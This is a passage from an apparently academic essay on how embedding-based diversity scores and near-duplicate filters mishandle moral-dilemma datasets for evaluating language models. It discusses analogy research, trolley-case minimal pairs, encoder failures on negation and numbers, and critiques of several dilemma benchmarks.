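The argument so far assumes that texts with the same roles pose the same conflict, but an example from Susilo and colleagues shows that they may not. Armin does fieldwork in a conflict zone and must decide whether to go on, since he may endanger himself and the people he studies. Jessica does market research in an economic hotspot, which endangers nobody, and it is hard to see what her dilemma would be. In a third version, Marcus carries out archaeological surveys in a territory that has become a war zone, so the danger remains.

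The same thing can happen to text A from the first section, about the doctor whose patient has an infection he could pass to his wife. With new fillers it might read: "A chef learns that her colleague, who has asked for secrecy, has a recipe he could pass to his wife. Should she tell the wife?" Every role is intact, but there is no longer a reason to break the confidence. Semantic roles record that somebody could pass something to somebody else, but not that the thing is harmful, and A was a dilemma because of the harm.

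"War zone" shares a word with "conflict zone" and means nearly the same, so "economic hotspot" will almost certainly score higher. Using CDM as a training objective, as Susilo and colleagues propose, would therefore reward a generator for dropping the danger, unless a separate check confirmed that the dilemma was still there.

If the distant version of a text has lost its conflict or acquired a new one, the distant pair does contain more variety of conflict, and a score that rates it higher is right by accident. The 75% to 91% figures therefore can't be read as error rates unless someone judges, for each set, whether the conflict stayed the same.

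Such judgements are difficult even for carefully matched texts, because professions have different rules. For *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) wrote templates that describe a tension without naming a profession, such as a competent person choosing a worse option against advice, and placed them in medicine, law, finance and national security. They took the correct answers from professional codes. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. A lawyer owes honesty first to the court, even at the client's expense. Moving a dilemma about honesty from a hospital to a courtroom may therefore change who is entitled to the truth, and so change the conflict. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi had to consult the professions' standards to find out which ones supported the same underlying relationship, and used a template only in those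 professions.

### Surface and relational similarity

Retelling a conflict in a new setting produces an analogy. *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993), a psychology paper on analogy, compares stories at three levels: their objects, their events, and the causal structure connecting the events. Two stories have *surface similarity* if they share objects and events, and *relational similarity* if they share events and causal structure, whatever the objects are. For example, "The glass tabletop gleamed like water" is a surface comparison, while "Heat is like water" is relational because heat flows in a similar way to water but looks nothing like it.

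The infection in text A and the exploding boiler in text B are relationally similar, because each gives a professional the same kind of reason to break a confidence. Text C is almost identical to A on the surface, but the patient in C could not infect his wife, so his illness does not provide that reason.

In one story from the experiments, a hunter shoots at Karla, an old hawk, with crude, featherless arrows and misses. She realises that he wants her feathers and offers him some, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at a hawk again. The relational match replaces the hawk with Zerdia, a small country whose warlike neighbour attacks it with badly aimed missiles. Zerdia sells the neighbour some of its excellent computers, and the neighbour promises peace. In the surface match, an eagle gives feathers to a sportsman in return for a promise, and he later shoots her with a bolt fitted with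 them.

In the second of four experiments, 36 students read 20 such stories mixed with 12 others. A week later they read 20 new stories, each matched to one of the originals, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Other participants saw the stories in pairs. Some rated how similar the two stories were, and others rated how *sound* the match was, meaning how well a reader could predict the second story from the first. All pairs shared their main events, so the table shows what else they shared.

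| Also shared | Originals recalled | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and causal structure | 56% | 4.41 | 4.50 |
| Objects only | 53% | 2.70 | 3.40 |
| Causal structure only | 12% | 4.16 | 4.09 |
| Neither | 9% | 2.58 | 2.88 |

Students were more than four times as likely to recall the original story when the new one had the same kinds of characters and objects, but shared causal structure made almost no difference to recall. When they had both stories in front of them and rated how sound the match was, they judged it by causal structure instead.

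The fourth experiment made it unlikely that the students had forgotten the causal structure of the original stories. Students again read the original stories, and a week later chose which of two new stories better matched an original. When both new stories shared the original's objects, the students picked the one with the right causal structure 82% of the time, so they must have remembered the structure. When neither new story shared the original's objects, they picked correctly 55% of the time, which is about chance, because they could not retrieve the structure without familiar objects.

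Earlier work on problem solving found something similar. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with radiation without destroying the healthy flesh around it. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions, and only about 10% of people thought of it. Among people who had first read a story about soldiers converging on a fort, about 30% did. A hint that the story might be relevant raised this to about 75%. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) write in *Reviving inert knowledge* that when one situation reminds people of another, the cause usually seems to be surface features such as characters and settings.

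A researcher looking for repeats among several hundred dilemmas relies partly on memory, so they could easily miss that the dilemma about the accountant's boiler has the same conflict as the one about the doctor's infection. The students had to remember for a week, so the problem may be smaller over an afternoon. Comparing texts side by side should work better. Participants rated purely relational matches as more similar than surface matches, even without being told to think about predictions.

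Gentner and colleagues' 1993 paper also outlines a computer model of these results, in which two processes run in sequence. The first counts how often each concept occurs in a story, stores the counts as a vector, and compares vectors by their dot product. This is fast enough to search a large memory, but it ignores how the concepts are connected. The second takes the few best candidates and aligns their causal structures in detail. Embedding dispersion resembles the first process without the second. The parallel is loose, since a modern encoder captures word order and much else that concept counts omit, but computing a cosine between two vectors doesn't match the reasons in one dilemma with the reasons in the other.

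### The use of several settings

A dilemma set with many settings still has an advantage, because a model's choice can depend on how a conflict is presented. Yuan and colleagues found this in 2024 when they gave models four versions of each dilemma. Two versions asked which of two actions to choose, and two asked whether the first action was better than the second, with the order of the actions swapped within each pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most consistent model, picked the same action in 96.1% of dilemmas when only the order of the actions in the first question changed, but in 82.7% across all four versions.

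Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and had a language model rewrite them without altering the conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found the conflict intact in all of them. Small edits, such as a different location or time of day, changed 7.5% of four models' verdicts. That is no more than chance variation, since about 8% of verdicts changed when the models were given the same post again. Retelling the post from a different point of view, or without the forum's usual phrases, changed 24.3% of verdicts.

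Those edits replaced one detail at a time rather than moving a whole story to a new place and profession. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi came closer to doing that. Twelve models agreed with the professional codes on confidentiality 90.6% of the time in medicine and 97.9% in finance, but on honesty the four domains differed by only 1.1 percentage points. Naming the profession instead of implying it made a difference of one point. Raising the stakes made an average difference of 10.3 points, even though the correct answer stayed the same. Llama 3.1 70B followed the doctor's duty of honesty every time when the omitted information was serious, and in 8.8% of cases when it was minor.

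The stakes are part of the conflict, so they should stay the same when a dilemma is retold in a new setting. But a writer can easily change them by accident, for instance by replacing an infection with a boiler that could kill several people. A researcher can't detect this from only one version of each conflict. If there are five versions and a model gives the same answer to four but a different answer to the fifth, the researcher can see which text to recheck.

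Other evidence of instability is harder to interpret. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report that up to 78% of answer pairs contradicted each other, although the model was supposed to apply the same ethical theory to the same situation. They tested three fairly small models, and their prompts varied the moral tension slightly as well as the style, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable responses to different questions. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) found more stability in everyday advice. Three models ranked benevolence and connection last among the values tested, both overall and within individual Reddit forums, though exploration and growth gained weight in career advice. Career forums probably differ from other forums in their conflicts as well as their settings.

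The number of settings a set needs depends on its purpose. For a broad ranking of values, the formula for related questions in the first section implies that a fixed number of dilemmas should cover as many conflicts as possible. But a set with one setting per conflict can't show whether a model's answers differ because of the conflicts or because of the settings. If a model protects the patient's secret and reveals the client's, it may be weighing the greater number of people at risk, or it may just react differently to medicine and accountancy. To find out, a researcher needs at least some conflicts in more than one setting. *CORDA (2026)*, a benchmark of 90 dilemmas in categories ranging from trolley problems to veterinary clinics, aims at this kind of comparison by testing whether models apply moral rules consistently when a dilemma's structure stays similar and its context changes.

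People who publish dilemma sets should report the number of conflicts and the number of settings separately, because adding conflicts and adding settings serve different purposes. Yuan and colleagues' set shows how simple this can be. They asked each of two language models for ten dilemmas for every combination of four value pairs and 23 domains, which comes to 1,840 before they removed the unusable ones. A reader learns far more from those numbers than from one dispersion score for the whole set, which would mix the 23 domains with the four value pairs. Dispersion scores are easier to interpret within a group of texts that a reader has already judged to pose the same conflict. There, a high score can indicate that the settings are varied, which is what Susilo and colleagues designed CDM to do.

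## What happens when nearly identical texts differ in the detail that decides the case?

Retelling a conflict in a new setting changes most of the words but not the choice. Moral philosophers often do the reverse. They change only one feature of a story and ask whether the right answer changes with it.

The trolley cases are the best-known example. In 1967 Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the choice to a bystander at a switch and compared it with a second case, in which the bystander stands on a footbridge beside a large man and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Yet in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 63% of philosophers favoured throwing the switch and 22% favoured pushing the man.

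Those who think the difference matters usually point out that the plan on the footbridge requires the man's body to stop the trolley, whereas turning the trolley at the switch would work even if the side track were empty. The harm is a means in one case and a side effect in the other. Utilitarians such as Peter Singer reply that the same number of people die, and attribute the reluctance to push to a gut reaction against violence at close quarters. Thomson also came to reject the contrast, arguing in 2008 that the bystander must not turn the trolley either.

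The footbridge case also differs from the switch case in more than one way, because the agent lays hands on someone and puts him in the path of a trolley that was heading for others. Thomson's loop case is a cleaner comparison with the switch. The side track curves back to the five, so the trolley would still reach them if the one man's body didn't stop it. His death is now a means of saving them, but the agent still only throws a switch. Thomson doubted that the extra track could make the act wrong.

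A writer can tell the switch case and the loop case in the same words except for a clause about an extra track. Two texts that differ only in one chosen detail are a *minimal pair*. Philosophers disagree about whether this detail is decisive. No diversity score could settle that disagreement, but a score has to reflect the extra track to be useful to either side.

### A feature's weight can depend on the others

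In 1975, James Rachels used a minimal pair, two cases that differ only in whether a man kills a child or lets him die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones comes in to drown his own cousin for the same reason, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

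Shelly Kagan objected to this kind of inference in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). It assumes that each feature adds a fixed amount to the case for or against an act, whatever the other features are. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, the assumption is that

$$V=w_1f_1+w_2f_2$$

where V is the moral standing of the act. Adding the first feature then always changes V by $w_1$, and a single well-chosen pair would reveal that weight. But the features might interact:

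$$V=w_1f_1+w_2f_2+w_{12}f_1f_2$$

The first feature now contributes $w_1$ in one story and $w_1+w_{12}$ in another, where $w_1$ and $w_{12}$ may cancel. For example, killing may be worse than letting die in most circumstances but no worse when both agents want the child dead.

Texts A and C also show that whether a detail decides a case depends on the rest of the story. The *not* in C removes the doctor's reason to warn her patient's wife, but it would make hardly any difference if the wife already had the infection in both texts. A minimal pair can therefore show that a fact matters in one story, but a fact that makes no difference there may still matter in another. To find out when it matters, a researcher has to vary several facts together.

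### Minimal pairs for language models

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces OffTheRails, a benchmark that varies three facts within each scenario: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it would happen anyway, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. GPT-4 filled in a template for each of 50 scenarios, and a program assembled the pieces into all eight combinations, for a total of 400 texts.

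In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a park, which would temporarily deprive residents of it. In the first version, the loss "would not happen" if Noor declined. In the second, it "would still happen because of a city mandate for construction". The two texts contain 50 distinct words in total and share 45 of them, for a Jaccard index of 0.90. GPT-4 couldn't reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the researchers generated the two kinds of scenario separately. Pairs that differ in whether the harm is a means or a side effect may therefore differ in other wording too.

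A hundred people rated 80 of the texts, from ten scenarios, on a five-point scale of moral permissibility.

| Comparison | Difference in permissibility | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 | −0.16 to −0.03 |
| Avoidable harm minus unavoidable harm | −0.24 | −0.31 to −0.18 |
| Action minus omission | +0.08 | 0.02 to 0.15 |

The researchers had predicted that all three differences would be negative, and the first two were, but only slightly. Fränken and colleagues report no credible effect of action, but the interval excludes zero in the unexpected direction, with harmful actions rated slightly more permissible than harmful omissions. They suspect that their omission stories confounded the comparison, because the agent in them fails to stop a colleague rather than letting events run their course. They had also left out scenarios with severe harm because earlier work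 suggested that severe harm masks the effects of the other factors, which is the sort of dependence between features that Kagan warned about.

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) uses much shorter pairs to search 14 models for the internal components that produce moral verdicts. The search began with 73 pairs of prompts ending in "is morally", and the two prompts in each pair call for opposite judgements. In one pair, comforting a crying child becomes mocking one. Each prompt has a moral subject, asks for a judgement of someone's conduct and contains the word *morally*, so a component that changes the answer could be responding to any of the three.

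To separate them, the researchers wrote 282 new pairs. Some concern morality, some other standards such as manners or prudence, and some involve no judgment of conduct. The two texts in each pair differ by one to three tokens (words or pieces of words), and each pair appears both with and without *morally*. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 of the pairs. The researchers kept the 227 pairs for which at least four annotators picked the intended better version, at least four identified the intended kind of standard, and some other conditions were met. Many of the features that had seemed to respond to morality responded mostly to the word *morally*.

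Writers of dilemmas can run into the same problem. If only one version of a pair contains a loaded word such as *betray*, a model may change its answer because of that word rather than the facts. The annotators' check is also worth copying, but it would need an extra question for dilemmas, because the pairs they checked compare better and worse conduct and don't set two duties against each other.

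### Why one word barely moves a score

Inserting a word into a text of N words breaks the n − 1 n-grams that ran across the gap and creates n new ones. If no n-gram repeats and the gap isn't near either end, the two texts share N − 2n + 2 n-grams out of N + 1:

$$J=\frac{N-2n+2}{N+1}$$

For texts A and C, where N is 25, this formula gives the same 0.88 for word pairs as before, and 19/26, or 0.73, for four-word sequences. Real dilemmas are usually longer, and in one of 200 words, inserting one *not* leaves the index at 0.99 for word pairs and 0.97 for four-word sequences. The formula has no term for the inserted word's meaning, so inserting *kindly* would lower the index by the same amount.

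An embedding could in principle do better. Many encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, compute a vector for each token and average them. If inserting *not* only added one more vector to A's 25, the effect would be tiny. Suppose the new vector is at right angles to the average and twice as long. The cosine between the old and new averages is then

$$\frac{25\times 0.5}{\sqrt{(25\times 0.5)^2+1}}\approx 0.997$$

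But the network's layers let each word change the vectors of the others before the averaging. The word *not* could change the vectors for *pass*, *infection* and every other word, and so move the embedding of the whole text a long way.

Whether an encoder separates two such texts depends on how it was trained. The usual training penalty pushes each text away from the others in its batch, but a random batch rarely contains a text's own negation, so the encoder is barely penalized for placing the two close together.

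In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences. They then trained the encoder MPNet to keep each sentence close to its hedged version ("will probably go") and far from its negated one ("will not go"). Before this training, "Global warming is real" was closer to "Global warming is a hoax" (cosine similarity 0.81) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78). Afterwards, the similarities were 0.39 and 0.85.

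So the network can represent the difference if training rewards it. However, the encoder got worse at other tasks. Its average over 56 general datasets fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its clustering score dropped from 43.7 to 36.9 and its retrieval score from 43.1 to 35.8. An encoder that separates opposites well may be worse at grouping texts by topic, which is what most users want from an encoder.

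### Negation, swapped roles and changed numbers

Other encoders give similar results for small edits. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested software that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and should flag any change in meaning. In one pair, the original began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and the rewrite replaced *withhold* with *administer*. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) takes a long sentence about research funding that "may be available" and compares a negated version with one in which the funding "may very well be available".

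| Encoder | Change to the text | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | *withhold* the drug → *administer* the drug | 0.96 |
| SONAR | funding may be available → negated | 0.98 |
| SONAR | funding may be available → may very well be available | 0.96 |
| MPNet | global warming is real → is a hoax | 0.81 |
| MPNet after negation training | global warming is real → is a hoax | 0.39 |

Encoders use different parts of the cosine scale, so 0.96 from one and 0.81 from another aren't comparable. The two SONAR rows are comparable, and in them the negation is closer to the original than the harmless rewording is. The software that Frias tested missed all 56 changes of meaning, with cosines between 0.83 and nearly 1. It did worse at weakened obligations (*must* to *should*) and altered quantities than at negation.

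Larger tests measure how often such errors occur. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and turns it back into a sentence. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". The researchers checked whether 29 encoders placed the original closer to a true paraphrase than to the altered sentence. The altered sentence was at least as close in 31% of cases when the edit replaced a word with its antonym, 29% when it was a negation, and 21% when it swapped the roles of two participants.

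*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) used similar edits in a harder task, in which an encoder has to match a text in another language to the English original rather than to an altered version. Negation was the easiest edit to handle, while role swaps and antonyms were harder, so the order of difficulty depends on the task. Accuracy was 16% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, although only one sentence in each paragraph had changed. This is a problem for dilemmas, which are usually a paragraph long and often depend on one clause.

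Encoders seem to do worse with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 encoders averaged 0.54 on a retrieval task that depends on numerical details, where guessing gives 0.5. Encoders built from large language models reached only 0.56. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers follows their spelling more than their value. The embedding of a dilemma with 100 lives at stake may therefore be closer to that of one with 1,000 than to that of one with 99.

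Newer encoders handle negation better. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) tested many models on pairs of documents that differ only in a negation. Each pair has two queries, one for each document, and a model succeeds only if it ranks the right document first for both. Random ranking succeeds 25% of the time.

| Model | Both queries right |
|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (encoder) | 8.1% |
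| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large (encoder) | 22.6% |
| GritLM-7B (encoder) | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o (reads the texts together) | 70.1% |
| o3-mini (reads the texts together) | 77.3% |

An encoder can do worse than chance because it places both documents at nearly the same point. The document slightly closer to one query then tends to be closer to the other query too, which makes one of the two rankings wrong. The language models in the last two rows process both documents together, so they don't depend on a single vector to preserve the negation.

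Size helps within one family of encoders, but it doesn't solve the problem. Michail and colleagues found that the accuracy of Qwen3-Embedding rose from 0.69 to 0.80 as it grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, yet the much smaller LaBSE, whose training included difficult near-misses, reached 0.88. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) added documents with negated facts to six search collections. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a score for how well the top results cover the relevant facts fell on five of the six by 0.09 to 0.27, in each case more than with BM25, which only matches keywords.

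Some evidence also favours embeddings. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two best encoders told them apart well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on a measure where chance is 0.5. But people rarely write such matched texts. In the same collection, a natural reversal had a Jaccard index of about 0.72 with the original, while a full restatement had only 0.06. The reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement in all 180 comparisons, but when word overlap was held equal, it moved the embedding more in 29 of 36. The collection has only ten pairs for each combination and labels from one person, so the exact figures could easily shift. The pattern suggests that encoders register reversals but that differences in wording outweigh them.

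### What a duplicate filter does to minimal pairs

Language models repeat themselves, so people who build datasets with them often remove near-duplicates. A typical filter drops any text whose similarity to one it has already kept exceeds a threshold. One filter that Frias tested, from the software library LangChain, uses a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95. When a text disagreed with the original, this filter dropped it between 20% and 90% of the time.

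If the similarity between A and C exceeds the threshold, the filter keeps only the one that comes first. If that is A, the set keeps an ordinary dilemma about confidentiality but loses the check on whether a model notices that the patient can't infect his wife. If it is C, the set keeps a doctor who has little reason to speak, with no other case to compare hers to. The filter also improves the set's measured diversity. At a cosine of 0.96, the Vendi score counts the pair as 1.10 items, so deleting C looks like removing redundancy.

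A filter would cut the OffTheRails benchmark from 400 texts to 50 if all eight versions of every scenario resembled the first version closely enough. If the first version of each scenario were always the one in which the harm is an avoidable means and the agent acts, all 50 remaining texts would be of that kind, and nobody could use them to study any of the three facts the benchmark varies.

Shuffling the file first would keep some of each kind, but the comparison would be much weaker. Suppose a model's response to a text is the sum of a part that depends on the scenario, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and an independent remainder with variance $\sigma_e^2$. With both versions of n scenarios, the scenario part cancels when we subtract one response from the other, and the average difference has variance $2\sigma_e^2/n$. If the filter leaves one version of each scenario, half of one kind and half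 of the other, nothing cancels and the variance is $4(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2)/n$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2)}{\sigma_e^2}=\frac{2}{1-\rho}$$

where ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from the scenario. If ρ is 0.5, a researcher needs four times as many scenarios to measure the effect of the changed detail as precisely as before. If it is 0.75, eight times.

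A better threshold may not exist. SONAR scored the negated funding sentence 0.98 and the harmless rewording 0.96, so any cut-off that removes the rewording also removes the negation. Frias found that the best cut-off for telling agreement from disagreement shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared. After the negation training by Truong and colleagues, a threshold of 0.6 would separate the two global-warming sentences correctly, but one example doesn't show that this would work for moral details that involve no negation.

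Duplicate filters are still useful, because most near-identical texts in a generated set really are duplicates, such as the same story with a different name or a few synonyms. Two texts that a model writes independently will rarely match in almost every word but differ only in the fact that decides the case. If a filter flags 100 pairs in such a set and three of them differ in a decisive detail, it is right about the other 97, and keeping those duplicates would make the set look larger than it is. If the researcher then deliberately adds 100 minimal pairs and the filter flags those too, it is right about 97 pairs out of 200, slightly less than half.

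Texts made from the same template may or may not be duplicates, depending on which slot changes. Changing *Anna* to *Maria* produces a duplicate, while changing *one tenant* to *forty tenants* may not. Whoever wrote the template knows which slots hold decisive facts and can label the texts so that the filter compares only texts from different scenarios. For sets without labels, a language model can read the two texts in each flagged pair together before anything is deleted. The NevIR results suggest that this would catch many of the differences that embeddings miss, though o3-mini still got more than a fifth of the pairs wrong.

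## What have these scores shown about real dilemma sets?

Researchers who publish sets of dilemmas rarely count the conflicts in them. More often they report a dispersion score, filter out similar texts or plot the embeddings, and treat the result as a sign of variety. Some sets include value labels or the prompts used to produce the dilemmas, so readers can check how much the embeddings reveal about the conflicts.

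### Four novelists and a language model

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model to argue about moral dilemmas. They used a larger model, Gemma-4 31B, to extract 185 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, 88 of them from *Les Misérables*, and kept those that passed a logical check. They also generated dilemmas without a literary source to see whether the source affected training.

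In an appendix, they compare the diversity of these sources using three encoders. Two of them, bge and Gemini's encoder, are for general text, while UniXcoder is for program code. The scores use 25 dilemmas from each source because larger sets tend to score higher. The last column of the table gives the number of different values that conflict in the dilemmas.

| Source | Vendi, bge | Vendi, UniXcoder | Vendi, Gemini | Effective rank (same order) | Values named |
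|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 3.79 | 7.02 | 2.75 | 22.40, 23.12, 21.97 | 16 |
| Dostoevsky | 3.89 | 6.67 | 2.71 | 22.02, 22.96, 21.22 | 20 |
| Austen | 3.51 | 6.29 | 2.39 | 22.53, 23.02, 21.95 | 24 |
| Melville | 4.41 | 6.62 | 3.10 | 22.71, 23.10, 22.31 | 25 |
| All four novelists | 4.39 | 6.97 | 3.27 | 22.63, 23.19, 22.20 | 25 |
| Synthetic | 6.48 | 7.96 | 3.78 | 22.19, 22.85, 22.07 | 31 |

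Hugo's dilemmas have a higher Vendi score than Austen's with every encoder, although they name only 16 values and Austen's name 24. The synthetic dilemmas, however, rank first on both measures. Across the five separate sources, the rank correlation between Vendi score and number of values is 0.7 with bge, 0.6 with Gemini and 0.1 with UniXcoder. Among the novelists alone it is 0.4, 0.2 and −0.8, so most of the agreement comes from the synthetic set.

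The value counts must also come from samples of 25, since the full literary pool contains more than 25 values. Gemma had to name exactly two values per dilemma, so the 185 dilemmas produced 370 mentions. The ten most common values account for 166 of these, and no other value occurs more than seven times. The remaining 204 mentions must therefore include at least 30 other values, which brings the total to at least 40. The counts and the Vendi scores thus use samples of the same size, but each sample is a single random draw, and Gemma might name more than 16 values in another 25 dilemmas from Hugo.

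The number of values is also only a rough guide to the number of conflicts. Sixteen values can form 120 pairs, so Hugo's 25 dilemmas could all have different value pairs. Gemma chose the value names freely, so it would have raised the count if it wrote "familial duty" in one place and "family loyalty" in another. The table shows that the Vendi score and the number of values can disagree, but not which is closer to the number of conflicts. Counting the distinct value pairs would have been more informative, and the data already contain them.

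Effective rank reverses the order of the two main sets: the literary pool scores slightly higher than the synthetic one with all three encoders. But the confidence intervals overlap, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that the two span a similar number of "semantic axes". This finding is weak because every value in the table lies between 21.2 and 23.2, close to the maximum of 25 for 25 texts.

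Vendi score and effective rank probably disagree because they treat what all the texts have in common differently. If every pair of texts in a set were equally similar, the bge Vendi scores of 4.39 for the literary dilemmas and 6.48 for the synthetic ones would correspond to cosines of about 0.7 and 0.6, so the literary dilemmas resemble one another more. On the same assumption, the literary embeddings would have an effective rank of about 19. The reported value is 22.63, which suggests that the researchers first subtracted the average embedding. Doing so removes whatever the texts share, such as a nineteenth-century setting. The synthetic set may therefore have the higher Vendi score partly because it isn't confined to one century.

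*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) uses agreement between encoders to support its ranking of methods for generating ideas. Rankings by Vendi score with other encoders had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one encoder. But encoders trained on similar data probably all give topic a large weight, so their agreement, including that of the three encoders on Hugo and Austen, could have little to do with conflicts.

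### Choosing queries that lie far apart

Embeddings can also help to select texts. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for gaps and contradictions in the written rules that AI companies set for their models' behaviour. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that earlier research had found in real conversations with Claude. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's question that made the two values compete, plus two versions in which the user strongly favours one of them. In one example, a user about to address a board wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will cut costs by 50%, with no caveats. More than 410,000 queries remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete texts.

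To measure the diversity of the queries, they used *k-center selection*. The aim is to choose k points so that no point in the whole set is far from a chosen one. Finding the best choice is too slow for large sets, so researchers use a greedy method. It starts with a random query and repeatedly adds the one farthest from everything in the selection T so far:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\,\min_{j\in T}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert$$

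Here $h_i$ is the embedding of query i. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues stopped when the next query was within 0.4 of one they had already selected, which for vectors of length 1 means a cosine of 0.92. All selected queries are therefore at least 0.4 apart in embedding space, which an average distance cannot guarantee. The method also keeps unusual queries that random sampling would probably miss.

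About 300,000 queries remained. According to the paper's main text, even the most similar of these elicit different behaviour from models, but the appendix describes them only as distinct enough to "potentially" do so. The appendix supports the threshold with pairs of queries, not with a comparison of models' responses to them.

The pair for the 0.4 threshold is a good example of one conflict told twice. In one query, a parent could become chief executive of a renewable-energy startup, and in the other, a parent could co-found a startup with a former colleague. Both would work 70 to 80 hours a week. Both have a son and a daughter, a struggling spouse, a child who wants a football coach, and memories of an absent father. Some facts that might matter do differ, such as the children's ages and how long the long hours would last, but both parents have to weigh a career against their family. (The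 appendix also prints one pair of questions about crime and race as the example for both 0.5 and 0.3, so one of those labels is probably a mistake.)

The way the researchers made the queries also limits the number of conflicts. The 300,000 selected queries come from at most 150,000 value pairs, so at least half of them repeat a pair. A version in which the user insists on one value may change the weight of the considerations, which could count as a new conflict if conflicts are distinguished finely. Even 150,000 pairs is an upper limit, because many of the 3,307 values must be near-synonyms.

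Different responses would not show that two queries pose different conflicts either. A model may react to the phrasing or, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found with repeated posts, answer the same text differently the next time. Conversely, a model may refuse two requests in the same words although they pose quite different conflicts.

In the paper, Claude 4 Opus scored how strongly twelve models' responses to each query favoured each of the two values, on a scale from 0 to 6. The disagreement score is the standard deviation across models, for whichever value gives the larger figure. It measures how much the models disagree on a single query, but doesn't show whether two queries divide them differently. A direct test of that would put neighbouring queries with the same value pair to the models several times each, and check whether the scores differ more between queries than between repeats of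 one query.

In a second selection, the researchers multiplied distances by disagreement to keep the more divisive of two similar queries. This suits their purpose, since a single divisive query can expose a contradiction in a company's rules, but it is bad for minimal pairs. If models disagree about text A, where the patient could infect his wife, and agree about text C, where he could not, the method will tend to keep A and drop C.

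Repeated conflicts become a bigger problem when other people use the set to rank values. The LessWrong post *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings* treats each question as a contest between two values and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which is related to Elo ratings. The analysis corrects for questions that favour one value, but it still counts questions that pose the same conflict as separate contests.

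### Maps of scenarios

A two-dimensional plot of embeddings can make a dataset look varied. *D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes such a plot for its 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. For each of 158 values, a language model wrote as many simple scenarios as it could. The researchers removed similar scenarios using the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had the language model write a dilemma for each of the main people involved, and filtered again. Human annotators then checked the dilemmas and added complications. In one finished dilemma, a pesticide dealer whose products have poisoned a river wants to sell safer ones, but his father objects and rival dealers threaten a boycott.

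The plot shows 2,500 of the dilemmas spread widely over the plane, with labels such as *school*, *hospital*, *journalist* and *border*. Hao and colleagues say it is meant to give an intuitive view of the concrete scenarios, not a strict clustering analysis. They reasonably conclude that the dataset covers many real-world settings, but some of the spread was inevitable because the filters had already removed texts that were close together. The first filter may also have been a poor guide to topic, since all-MiniLM-L6-v2 was trained mainly on English.

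A stronger claim in the same appendix is that the procedure guarantees a broad range of dilemma types. The value labels are better evidence for this than the plot. The dilemmas fall into 16 broader categories, from 188 dilemmas about health to 1,235 about human rights. The exponential of the entropy of these counts gives an effective number of 13.3 categories, so the set is fairly balanced.

But each label names only the value that the main character is trying to honour. The prompt also asks for obstacles to acting on that value, including pressure from other people and lack of money. The pesticide dealer risks bankruptcy. In another example, a property company's lawyer wants broken security cameras repaired but could lose the job that supports a family. If this pattern is common, many of the dilemmas set a different good cause against the same personal loss. The three printed examples are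 too few to show how common it is, and a plot organised by places and professions can't show it either.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models on computer-generated pictures of moral dilemmas. To check the pictures, the researchers had Gemini write captions, then plotted the embeddings of the captions' words with t-SNE, an algorithm that arranges points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close, though the gaps between clusters may mean little. The words formed clusters that matched the intended moral dimensions, and the researchers took this as confirmation that the pictures preserve the moral distinctions. But captions describe objects and places, which usually differ between dilemmas about different moral concerns. The clusters could therefore appear even if a picture omitted the fact that makes the scene a dilemma.

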